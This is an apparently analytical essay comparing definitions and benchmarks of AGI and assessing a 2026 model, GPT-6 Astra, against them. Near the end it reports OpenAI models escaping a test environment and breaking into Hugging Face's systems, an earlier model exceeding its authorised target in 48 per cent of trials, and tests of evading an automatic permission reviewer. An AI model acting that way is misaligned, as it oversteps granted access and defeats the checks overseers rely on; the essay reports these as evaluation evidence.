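The separate scale for autonomy fits the distinction between general intelligence and general agency. An Expert AGI could be used only as a tool that summarises documents on request. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but Morris and colleagues say that less autonomy may be better for some purposes. They expect full autonomy to work well only at the Virtuoso level or above.

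Metacognition is the part of the scheme closest to an agency condition. Morris and colleagues use the word for abilities such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They consider these prerequisites for generality because no developer can prepare a system for every use. They also want tests of theory of mind. All of these are still capabilities that a tester could examine from outside. A system that learned a card game during a conversation and then forgot it could pass a test of learning without any self-revision.

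Because the comparison is with skilled adults, testers would compare a system's English only with that of fluent speakers, and presumably its baking knowledge only with that of bakers. An accountant who has never baked would fall far below the median baker, and far below the median in most other trades too. On that reading, hardly any human would be a Competent AGI, unless credit for being able to learn a trade made up for not knowing it. Morris and colleagues do not propose a set of tasks or settle how many a system must pass, so it is hard to tell how severe this problem would be.

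### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, chose a different reference point, a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which test results tend to go together in people. Each ability is worth 10 per cent, and a system that reaches 100 per cent is AGI. These were the results in October 2025:

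| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

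The zeros for long-term memory storage are directly relevant to self-revision. One of the sample tasks is to format a balance sheet by a standard that the user explained earlier in the week. A system that remembered the standard and applied it unprompted would have made a lasting change to how it works, although the standard would have come from the user. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the lack of this ability to amnesia. They also warn that developers disguise this lack with "capability contortions", such as feeding a model huge amounts of text so that its working memory can substitute for long-term memory.

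Whether a file of notes would count as a contortion depends on whether the file is treated as part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a proper memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, and they don't accept searching an external database as a substitute. But an agent that consults, corrects and acts on its notes does much of what they want memory to do.

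The other conditions get little weight. Theory of mind is worth 2 per cent of the total, and planning and adaptation are worth 1 per cent each. GPT-5 scored full marks for theory of mind but nothing for adaptation, which includes the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. One sample question on theory of mind uses the story of the mouldy crisps, but it covers only whether the shopper knows about the mould, not the harder question of what she will do. The ten abilities include no test of negotiation or of whether a system has values.

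### Ten faculties and a human sample

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these. Testers would give an AI system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks, with the same tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The result would be a profile showing the share of the sample that the system outperforms in each faculty, with no total score.

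A profile can show a weakness that an average hides. A system at the 95th percentile in nine faculties and the 20th in learning would average 87.5, even though four people in five learn better than it does. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median in all ten would match at least half of the sample, but this understates the achievement. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in every one. They are related in people, so the true share is larger, but it must still be well below half.

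Learning here includes picking up skills by practice, by watching others and from rewards. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only in training or within a conversation, and that an AI system should be able to keep what it learns. Metacognition covers what a system knows about its own abilities, whether it notices its mistakes, and whether it changes its approach as a result. It includes choosing a better learning strategy, such as dropping material one already knows. A lasting change of this kind would count as structural self-revision in Koch's terms, but the change can also be temporary, as when a student adopts a strategy for a single afternoon.

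The framework by Burnell and colleagues is the only one of these definitions that covers deliberate interaction in detail. Under social cognition, it lists cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception, and marks the last two as possibly harmful. It covers value appraisal less fully. Executive functions include setting goals and resolving conflicts between them, but the framework leaves out propensities such as how well a system's conduct fits human values.

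The framework had no results for real systems when it appeared in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, so the faculties closest to the four conditions were among the hardest to measure.

### Paid work and open-ended trials

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most economically valuable work. Doing better than people is a performance criterion, but "highly autonomous" describes how the system works, so the definition is partly about agency. It would exclude a system that could do most jobs only with a person directing every step. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and that a system might be able to do a job it is not legally allowed to take.

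Earnings alone are a worse measure. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested giving an AI system \$100,000 and several months to turn it into \$1 million. A program that could only trade copper might do that in a lucky year. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered a threshold of \$100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

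The Remote Labor Index measures the finished work of AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. Mantas Mazeika and others at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI introduced it in October 2025. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and its score is the share of projects on which human judges rate its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent at launch. An agent gets no score while it works, so it has to judge for itself when a drawing is good enough. But it works from a fixed brief and does not have to negotiate with the client or learn anything that lasts beyond the project.

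Shane Legg, who helped write three of the definitions above, has since described a test for what he calls minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. The system first attempts a large set of tasks with known human performance. If it does well enough on all of them, a team spends a month or two looking for any other cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. The system passes if the team finds none.

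Open-ended probing catches rare gaps that a fixed test would miss. Suppose a system fails one in a thousand of the tasks that people can typically do. A test of 200 random tasks has an 18 per cent chance of including a failure, and a test of 2,000 has an 86 per cent chance. Testers who follow up signs of weakness should find failures more often than random sampling does. The danger is that the test becomes too strict, since two months of determined probing would surely find some ordinary thing that any given adult cannot do, such as following a map. The testers would need to give a few people the same test.

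Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the Google Brain research team, proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" around the start of 2026. A judge designs several days of work for a person or AI system using a computer with internet access and ordinary software, including video calls. For example, the worker might train as a call-centre agent, then take calls and get feedback. The AI system passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person. Ng's test measures usefulness rather than the ability to pass as human, which was the criterion in Alan Turing's original 1950 test. Morris and colleagues remark that Turing's test mostly shows how easily people can be fooled.

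Because the judge can invent the job, no one can practise for it beforehand. A call-centre trainee also has to revise her beliefs about a caller's problem and may have to calm the caller down, so the test could cover two or three of the conditions. But a few days is too short to show that a change in method lasts, and the judge still provides the feedback.

### The case for measuring results

An outside tester can repeat a performance test without access to a model's weights, which is useful because companies often keep the inner workings of their systems secret. Evidence for the four conditions is harder to get, because the best tests require the owner's help to delete notes, copy the agent or alter its internal activity.

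Judging by results also avoids wrong guesses about what intelligence requires. A definition based on Steunebrink and colleagues' negative judgment of deep learning, for instance, would have disqualified today's language models in advance. A common set of tasks lets researchers compare a person with a machine, or this year's model with last year's, even if the two work in entirely different ways.

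Legg and Hutter make a more ambitious argument against the objection that a system might perform well without understanding anything. They argue that if understanding affects performance in some situation, a measure that covers every situation already includes it, and if it never affects performance, there is no practical reason to care. They apply the same reasoning to Block's machine, the giant table of ready-made replies, which would count as highly intelligent if it could succeed everywhere.

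The argument also applies to the four conditions, and it is hard to fault for universal intelligence. If self-revision helps a grocer, it will raise the grocer's score on a test that covers every kind of shop for long enough. But real tests are finite, and most last minutes or hours. A benchmark of short tasks will give the same score to a system that can revise itself and one that cannot.

### Averages, rehearsal and the outside scorer

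Adding up scores treats different abilities as interchangeable. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90 per cent with no long-term memory storage, so they recommend publishing the full profile. Henry Molaison might have scored about the same. As with self-revision, his case raises the question of whether he should lose ten points or fail outright. Equal weighting deducts ten points without an argument for that choice. Multiplying the ten scores would give him zero, which seems no better.

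A system can also be prepared specifically for any fixed test. Legg and Hutter compare this problem to defining randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of tests, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore preferred to define the concept first and treat every test as an imperfect check. Their worry applies especially to tests borrowed from human psychology, which assume that the test taker is not a collection of programs written to answer that type of question. That assumption is safe for a schoolchild but was never safe for a computer, and the history of the ARC tests suggests that training can produce something similar to such programs without anyone writing them by hand. Private questions, rewording and newly invented tasks all help, but they make results from different years harder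 to compare.

The hardest gap to repair is in value appraisal, because all these definitions assume that someone other than the system knows what a good result is. That is not a problem for chess or arithmetic. But when the grocery agent has to choose between £200 more profit and ten customers who trust the date on the milk, there may be no correct answer to mark it against. The test of appraisal described earlier avoided this problem by first establishing what the agent preferred and then checking whether it acted accordingly. That test still measures behaviour and yields a number, so value appraisal can be tested. But it scores each agent against the agent's own standard, so two agents with opposite standards could both get full marks, which none of the definitions here allows for.

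In the table below, a definition "captures" a condition if a system would do badly without it, "touches" it if some tasks require a weaker or narrower form, and "ignores" it if it makes no difference to the result. The entries for minimal AGI depend on what the testers think of trying.

| Definition or test | Self-revision | Value appraisal | Purposeful action from revisable knowledge | Deliberate interaction |
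|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (2007) | Ignores | Ignores | Captures | Touches |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Ignores | Touches | Touches | Touches |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (2019) | Touches | Ignores | Touches | Ignores |
| Levels of AGI (2023) | Touches | Ignores | Touches | Touches |
| Ten equally weighted abilities (2025) | Touches | Ignores | Touches | Touches |
| Remote Labor Index (2025) | Ignores | Touches | Touches | Ignores |
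| Minimal AGI with open-ended probing | Touches | Touches | Captures | Touches |
| Turing-AGI Test | Touches | Ignores | Captures | Touches |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Ignores | Touches | Captures | Touches |
| Ten faculties with a human sample (2026) | Touches | Touches | Captures | Captures |

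## Two kinds of verdict on the AI systems of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within three days two of the industry's best-known executives had said that AGI was here. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters to decide for themselves but added, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Reece, *Reaching AGI*, 2026). Axios quoted his parting words to them in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) that AGI had become a marketing term. The term once had legal force as a contractual trigger in an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, but Brockman said that this no longer applied.

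Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which made the chips that trained Astra. On 6 September he announced that AGI had arrived, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. He had already said so in March. According to Fortune (2026), when an interviewer asked him when AI would be able to build a technology company worth \$1 billion, Huang replied that it already could, since nobody had said the company must stay that valuable. Fox Business's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* gives a different definition from Huang and Nvidia, top-tier scores on professional exams in a range of fields, which a system could easily achieve without being able to keep a company solvent.

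### What the AGI Society found

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, replied on 10 September. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold, and compares Astra with the tests researchers had proposed. The table gives its main figures, apart from ARC-AGI-3, beside the best result that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports for any Claude model.

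| Test | Field | Astra | Best Claude model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Computer use | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Computer use | 59.3% | 55.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Academic questions | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% | 31.4% |

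Astra leads on most of these tests, often narrowly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam and on an index that combines many tests (65.7 to 61.2). Anyone who considers Astra an AGI because of its scores would struggle to explain why Fable 5.1 was not already one.

The society found no generally accepted test for AGI, and Astra had no direct result on many of the tests that researchers have proposed. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something that its designers cannot explain. Other proposals include Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a high score in mathematics does not show that a system could pass it.

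The society also warned against crediting Astra with another system's work. According to OpenAI, an internal model had just produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra put the proposed proof into a form that a computer could check. The solution still needed independent scrutiny, and even if it is right, only the conversion into that form is evidence about Astra.

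Researchers who had worked on general intelligence for years also disagreed about Astra. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, because mastering it makes an unlimited range of other abilities possible. People can lose their language through brain damage and still play chess, but he sees no such separation in language models. He dates AGI to the first large language models, so on his view Astra is an AGI but came years after the first one.

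Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness does not think today's systems qualify. He expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a person, to have read far less, and to learn and reason better. Goertzel found that Astra did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. That may be true of his own use, but Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best figure of 240, and very few people could have done that at any speed.

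### One model with two scores

Brockman emphasized ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores for the model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. Both scores came from the same weights, and only the harness differed.

In the standard harness, the model carries forward the notes it writes but loses the reasoning behind them. The other harness uses OpenAI's own settings. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and when a conversation gets too long, it replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

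| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores come from different rows. Scores in the two harnesses differed by 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort. Effort mattered a great deal in the standard harness, but with OpenAI's settings the model did nearly as well at the lowest effort as at the highest. This suggests that in the standard harness the model spent much of its extra thinking recovering what it had already worked out.

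OpenAI had found the same thing with an earlier model. In July it published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports that GPT-5.6 Sol worked out each game afresh at every move because the harness discarded its reasoning. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

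The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's effect. The same two settings got Sol to only 38.3 per cent, so most of the rise from there to Astra's 99.9 must be due to the newer model, even allowing for a different set of games. But OpenAI's launch table overstates the model's effect by putting Astra's 99.9 beside Sol's 7.8, with only a footnote to explain that Astra ran in OpenAI's harness. In the standard harness, the score still rose substantially, from 7.8 to 62.7.

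The two scores belong to different systems, so neither is the true one. One system consists of the model and its own notes, and the other also includes software that preserves the model's train of thought. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and thinks a future AGI should manage with it. The harness that preserves reasoning is closer to how people use the model. It is arguably also closer to how people play, since the human testers could remember their reasoning between moves, even without a scratch pad.

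A harness can also hold a model back. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that some of the instructions OpenAI's staff had carefully written for earlier models now make Astra's work worse, because it finds better methods by itself. He also dismisses as "details" whether a system keeps its memories in its weights or in a scratchpad. He is right if the aim is to measure results, and an agent's notes can also count as its knowledge under the four conditions. But the scratchpad must then be treated as part of the system in every claim about it, so a company that includes the notes when it reports a score must also include them when it says what "the model" can do.

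### Why a full score is not proof

ARC Prize says it does not claim that Astra is AGI, and when it launched the games it said that a full score would not prove a system was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test a very small part of that range of skills. Their rules involve no chance and their goals are fixed, whereas working in a shop involves late deliveries and an owner who may not know what she wants.

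Astra's efficiency is impressive. At maximum effort, with OpenAI's settings, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to remain a dividing line between people and machines. However, counting actions measures only the experience a player gains during the game. Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes into account what the player knew beforehand, and Astra's training gave it more text than any person could read in many lifetimes. The score therefore does not answer Bach's objection.

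The human standard is also higher than the average tester's performance, because it excludes everyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. If the games Astra played were about as hard, it beat the average tester even in the harness that gave it the lower score.

### Paid work and easy questions

Results since September complicate the assessment. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects. The best agent had scored 2.5 per cent thirteen months earlier. The same table lists Astra at about 21 per cent.

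OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Astra succeeded on far fewer than half the projects, even though the index counts ties as successes and the charter's definition does not. The projects are only a sample of the work people do remotely, so these figures can't settle whether Astra met the definition, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who says it did.

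The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age he was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Kelly and colleagues at Google ran a similar search in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, basing them on questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86 per cent when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

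A model that always got the same few questions wrong would score the same on both measures, so the drop means that the mistakes are scattered. If each answer has an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, the chance of five right answers in a row is $0.97^5 \approx 0.86$. An agent with that error rate that made 20 decisions a week would have only a 54 per cent chance of getting through a week without a mistake. That may be good enough for a shopkeeper who can correct an order the next day, but it would be alarming in a pharmacist.

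Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, and longer reasoning helped much less with those than with text. These failures are weak evidence about agency, because a person with poor eyesight can revise her methods and bargain as well as anyone.

### Astra on the four conditions

The verdicts in the next table apply to Astra together with its notes and a harness that lets it use them. "Not tested" means the launch results contain no test of the condition.

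| Condition | Verdict | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-revision | Partly met | Writes its own notation and tools, and goes on using them during a game | Changes that last and help with later, different jobs |
| Value appraisal | Partly met | Stays within its authorised limits even when that means failing | Judgements between outcomes that nobody had ruled on |
| Purposeful action from revisable knowledge | Met, in closed games | Works out rules and goals, checks its predictions and plans with the result | The same in a world with chance, delay and unannounced change |
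| Deliberate interaction | Not tested | None on bargaining or persuasion | A partner with interests of its own |

The case for purposeful action is the strongest. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox to run its own code in. Astra wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and then for the patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened, which a player with a fixed routine would have had no reason to do. OpenAI also says Astra takes on new requirements mid-job without losing the original goal, which Steunebrink and colleagues would call working on command, but it gives no figure for this.

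The same episode counts towards self-revision because the tools changed how Astra played from then on, although it made a new set for each game. OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, now lets Astra keep notes through a long job and search its earlier work, so a rule it adopts can still guide it hours later. Nobody has published a comparison with frozen copies to show whether such notes make it better at the next job. Without the notes, the verdict on self-revision would be "not met". OpenAI told reporters that other models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, but this doesn't count as self-revision because OpenAI was changing its own methods.

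The evidence on values comes out of an accident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and could make progress by going beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had refused it permission, even when OpenAI had made the reviewer easy to evade and the task impossible without evading it.

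Giving up success to keep to a standard is much of what value appraisal requires, even though OpenAI supplied the standard. But respecting a limit on one's actions is a narrower ability than judging which outcome is better, as in a choice between profit and the trust of ten regular customers. OpenAI also designed the first test around a failure it already knew about, and good behaviour in familiar dilemmas has been a poor predictor of behaviour in new ones.

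OpenAI says that Astra asks its user a question when the answer could change the result, and waits for a reply before doing anything consequential. This is a first step toward deliberate interaction, but the user and the agent share a goal. Interaction is harder with someone whose interests conflict with the agent's task, such as a supplier who would rather not reveal her lowest price.

### Where the verdicts part

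The performance-based definitions disagree about Astra, so there is no single verdict to compare with this table. Astra very probably qualifies by Nvidia's standard of professional exams. Evidence from paid work suggests that it does not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. Erika Johnson describes an essay by four scholars at the University of California San Diego who look for both depth and breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They concluded that language models were AGI by reasonable standards before Astra existed. These verdicts differ from each other as much as any verdict based on results differs from one based on agency.

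Different kinds of progress would change the two verdicts. Suppose Astra's successor draws and programs better, and so produces work as good as the freelancers' on 90 per cent of the projects. Under the charter that would be a huge step, but the table of conditions would not change, because the projects test neither bargaining nor lasting change. Now suppose the successor stays at 21 per cent but carries lessons from one job to another and learns what each client cares about. Three entries in the table might then improve without changing the charter's verdict.

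Someone who wants an animation by Friday should care about the 90 per cent. The grocer who is leaving her shop for a year has reason to prefer the second machine, at least if its mistakes do little harm, because it should improve over the year.

Some critics of benchmarks want something other than agency. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that strong results on many tests are not enough, because flexibility, generality and reliability still seem to be missing in real use. It also criticises definitions that rely on observable behaviour. But reliability can be observed in behaviour, and *Humanity's First Exam* measured it by asking questions more than once. Better tests can therefore address the complaint about reliability without explaining how a system works.

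### Facts or words

A dispute is at least partly about facts if the two sides expect different things to happen. Walsh's wager is factual, because a few patient people with a list of childish tasks could settle it. But Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree about everything Astra can do and how much text it needed and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent, so more testing would not settle their dispute.

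*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) offers a procedure for such cases. The first step is to score each definition on five criteria for its fitness to decide public claims. The second is to identify who wrote the definition, who profits from it, who certifies the result and who may change it. Aguilera Briones tested the procedure on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, checking it against six families of definition.

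The claim held only under the family that counts task performance alone, not under those based on levels of capability, psychological test batteries or skill acquisition. Under the economic family, it could not be settled without evidence that machines were replacing workers, and the last position rules out a yes-or-no answer. The claim is persuasive partly because it pairs "well-educated adult", the standard Hendrycks and colleagues apply to a full range of abilities including long-term memory, with "many cognitive tasks", which is a much weaker requirement.

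The evidence in that trial dates from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry solved 24 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI reports 95 per cent for Astra. Today's systems might therefore come closer to qualifying as AGI under the skill-acquisition definitions, and the Remote Labor Index provides some evidence for judging them under the economic definitions. New results can evidently change the verdict under a given definition, but they can't settle which definition to use. Aguilera Briones also did all the scoring alone and says that others need to repeat it.

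Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the choice depends on what people value, and that the term "AGI" hides this. One trap they describe is an "illusion of consensus", in which people who use the same word assume they want the same thing. OpenAI's charter hides such a choice in its phrase "economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation of AI at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society decides to reward. A parent's childcare, for example, may not count even though a nanny's does. The four conditions also involve a choice, since they give weight to independence, which a hospital buying diagnostic software may not want.

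The dispute is partly about words, but the choice of words has financial consequences. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Walsh remarked that it needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. That doesn't make Brockman wrong, but it is a reason to want someone else to judge whether AGI has been achieved. The same applies to Huang, whose company sells the chips.

One complaint about demanding definitions is that hardly any human would satisfy them. Taken literally, Bach's description excludes everyone, because it requires a system to be more compact than a human. He may have meant it to describe what good design would achieve, not to set a minimum. No one person can acquire "any skill a human can" either, since that person may have no ear for music or be afraid of heights. Developers can reasonably aim that high, because they can copy one system a million times and use it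 in every trade. But a system that can't acquire every human skill may still be as general as the people who built it.

The complaint resembles the charge that sceptics move the goalposts. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes that charge against Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, who had responded to Huang within hours, saying he offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus helped to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but in September he appealed to ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher. The two had agreed that success at eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Some, such as making Nobel-worthy discoveries, are far beyond most people, so Forrester has a point about how high the standard is. Another task is to turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer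 can check, which is the job OpenAI gave Astra with the proposed Navier–Stokes proof.

But Marcus and Brundage published their list at the end of 2024, long before Astra, and it had not changed since. ARC Prize also gave its warning about full scores in advance. Standards for AGI can also be loosened. Huang's have included a billion-dollar company that need not last and a set of professional exams, and in September he gave no specific standard. Brockman's company has had a definition of AGI in its charter since 2018, but at the launch he left readers to decide whether the system was AGI.
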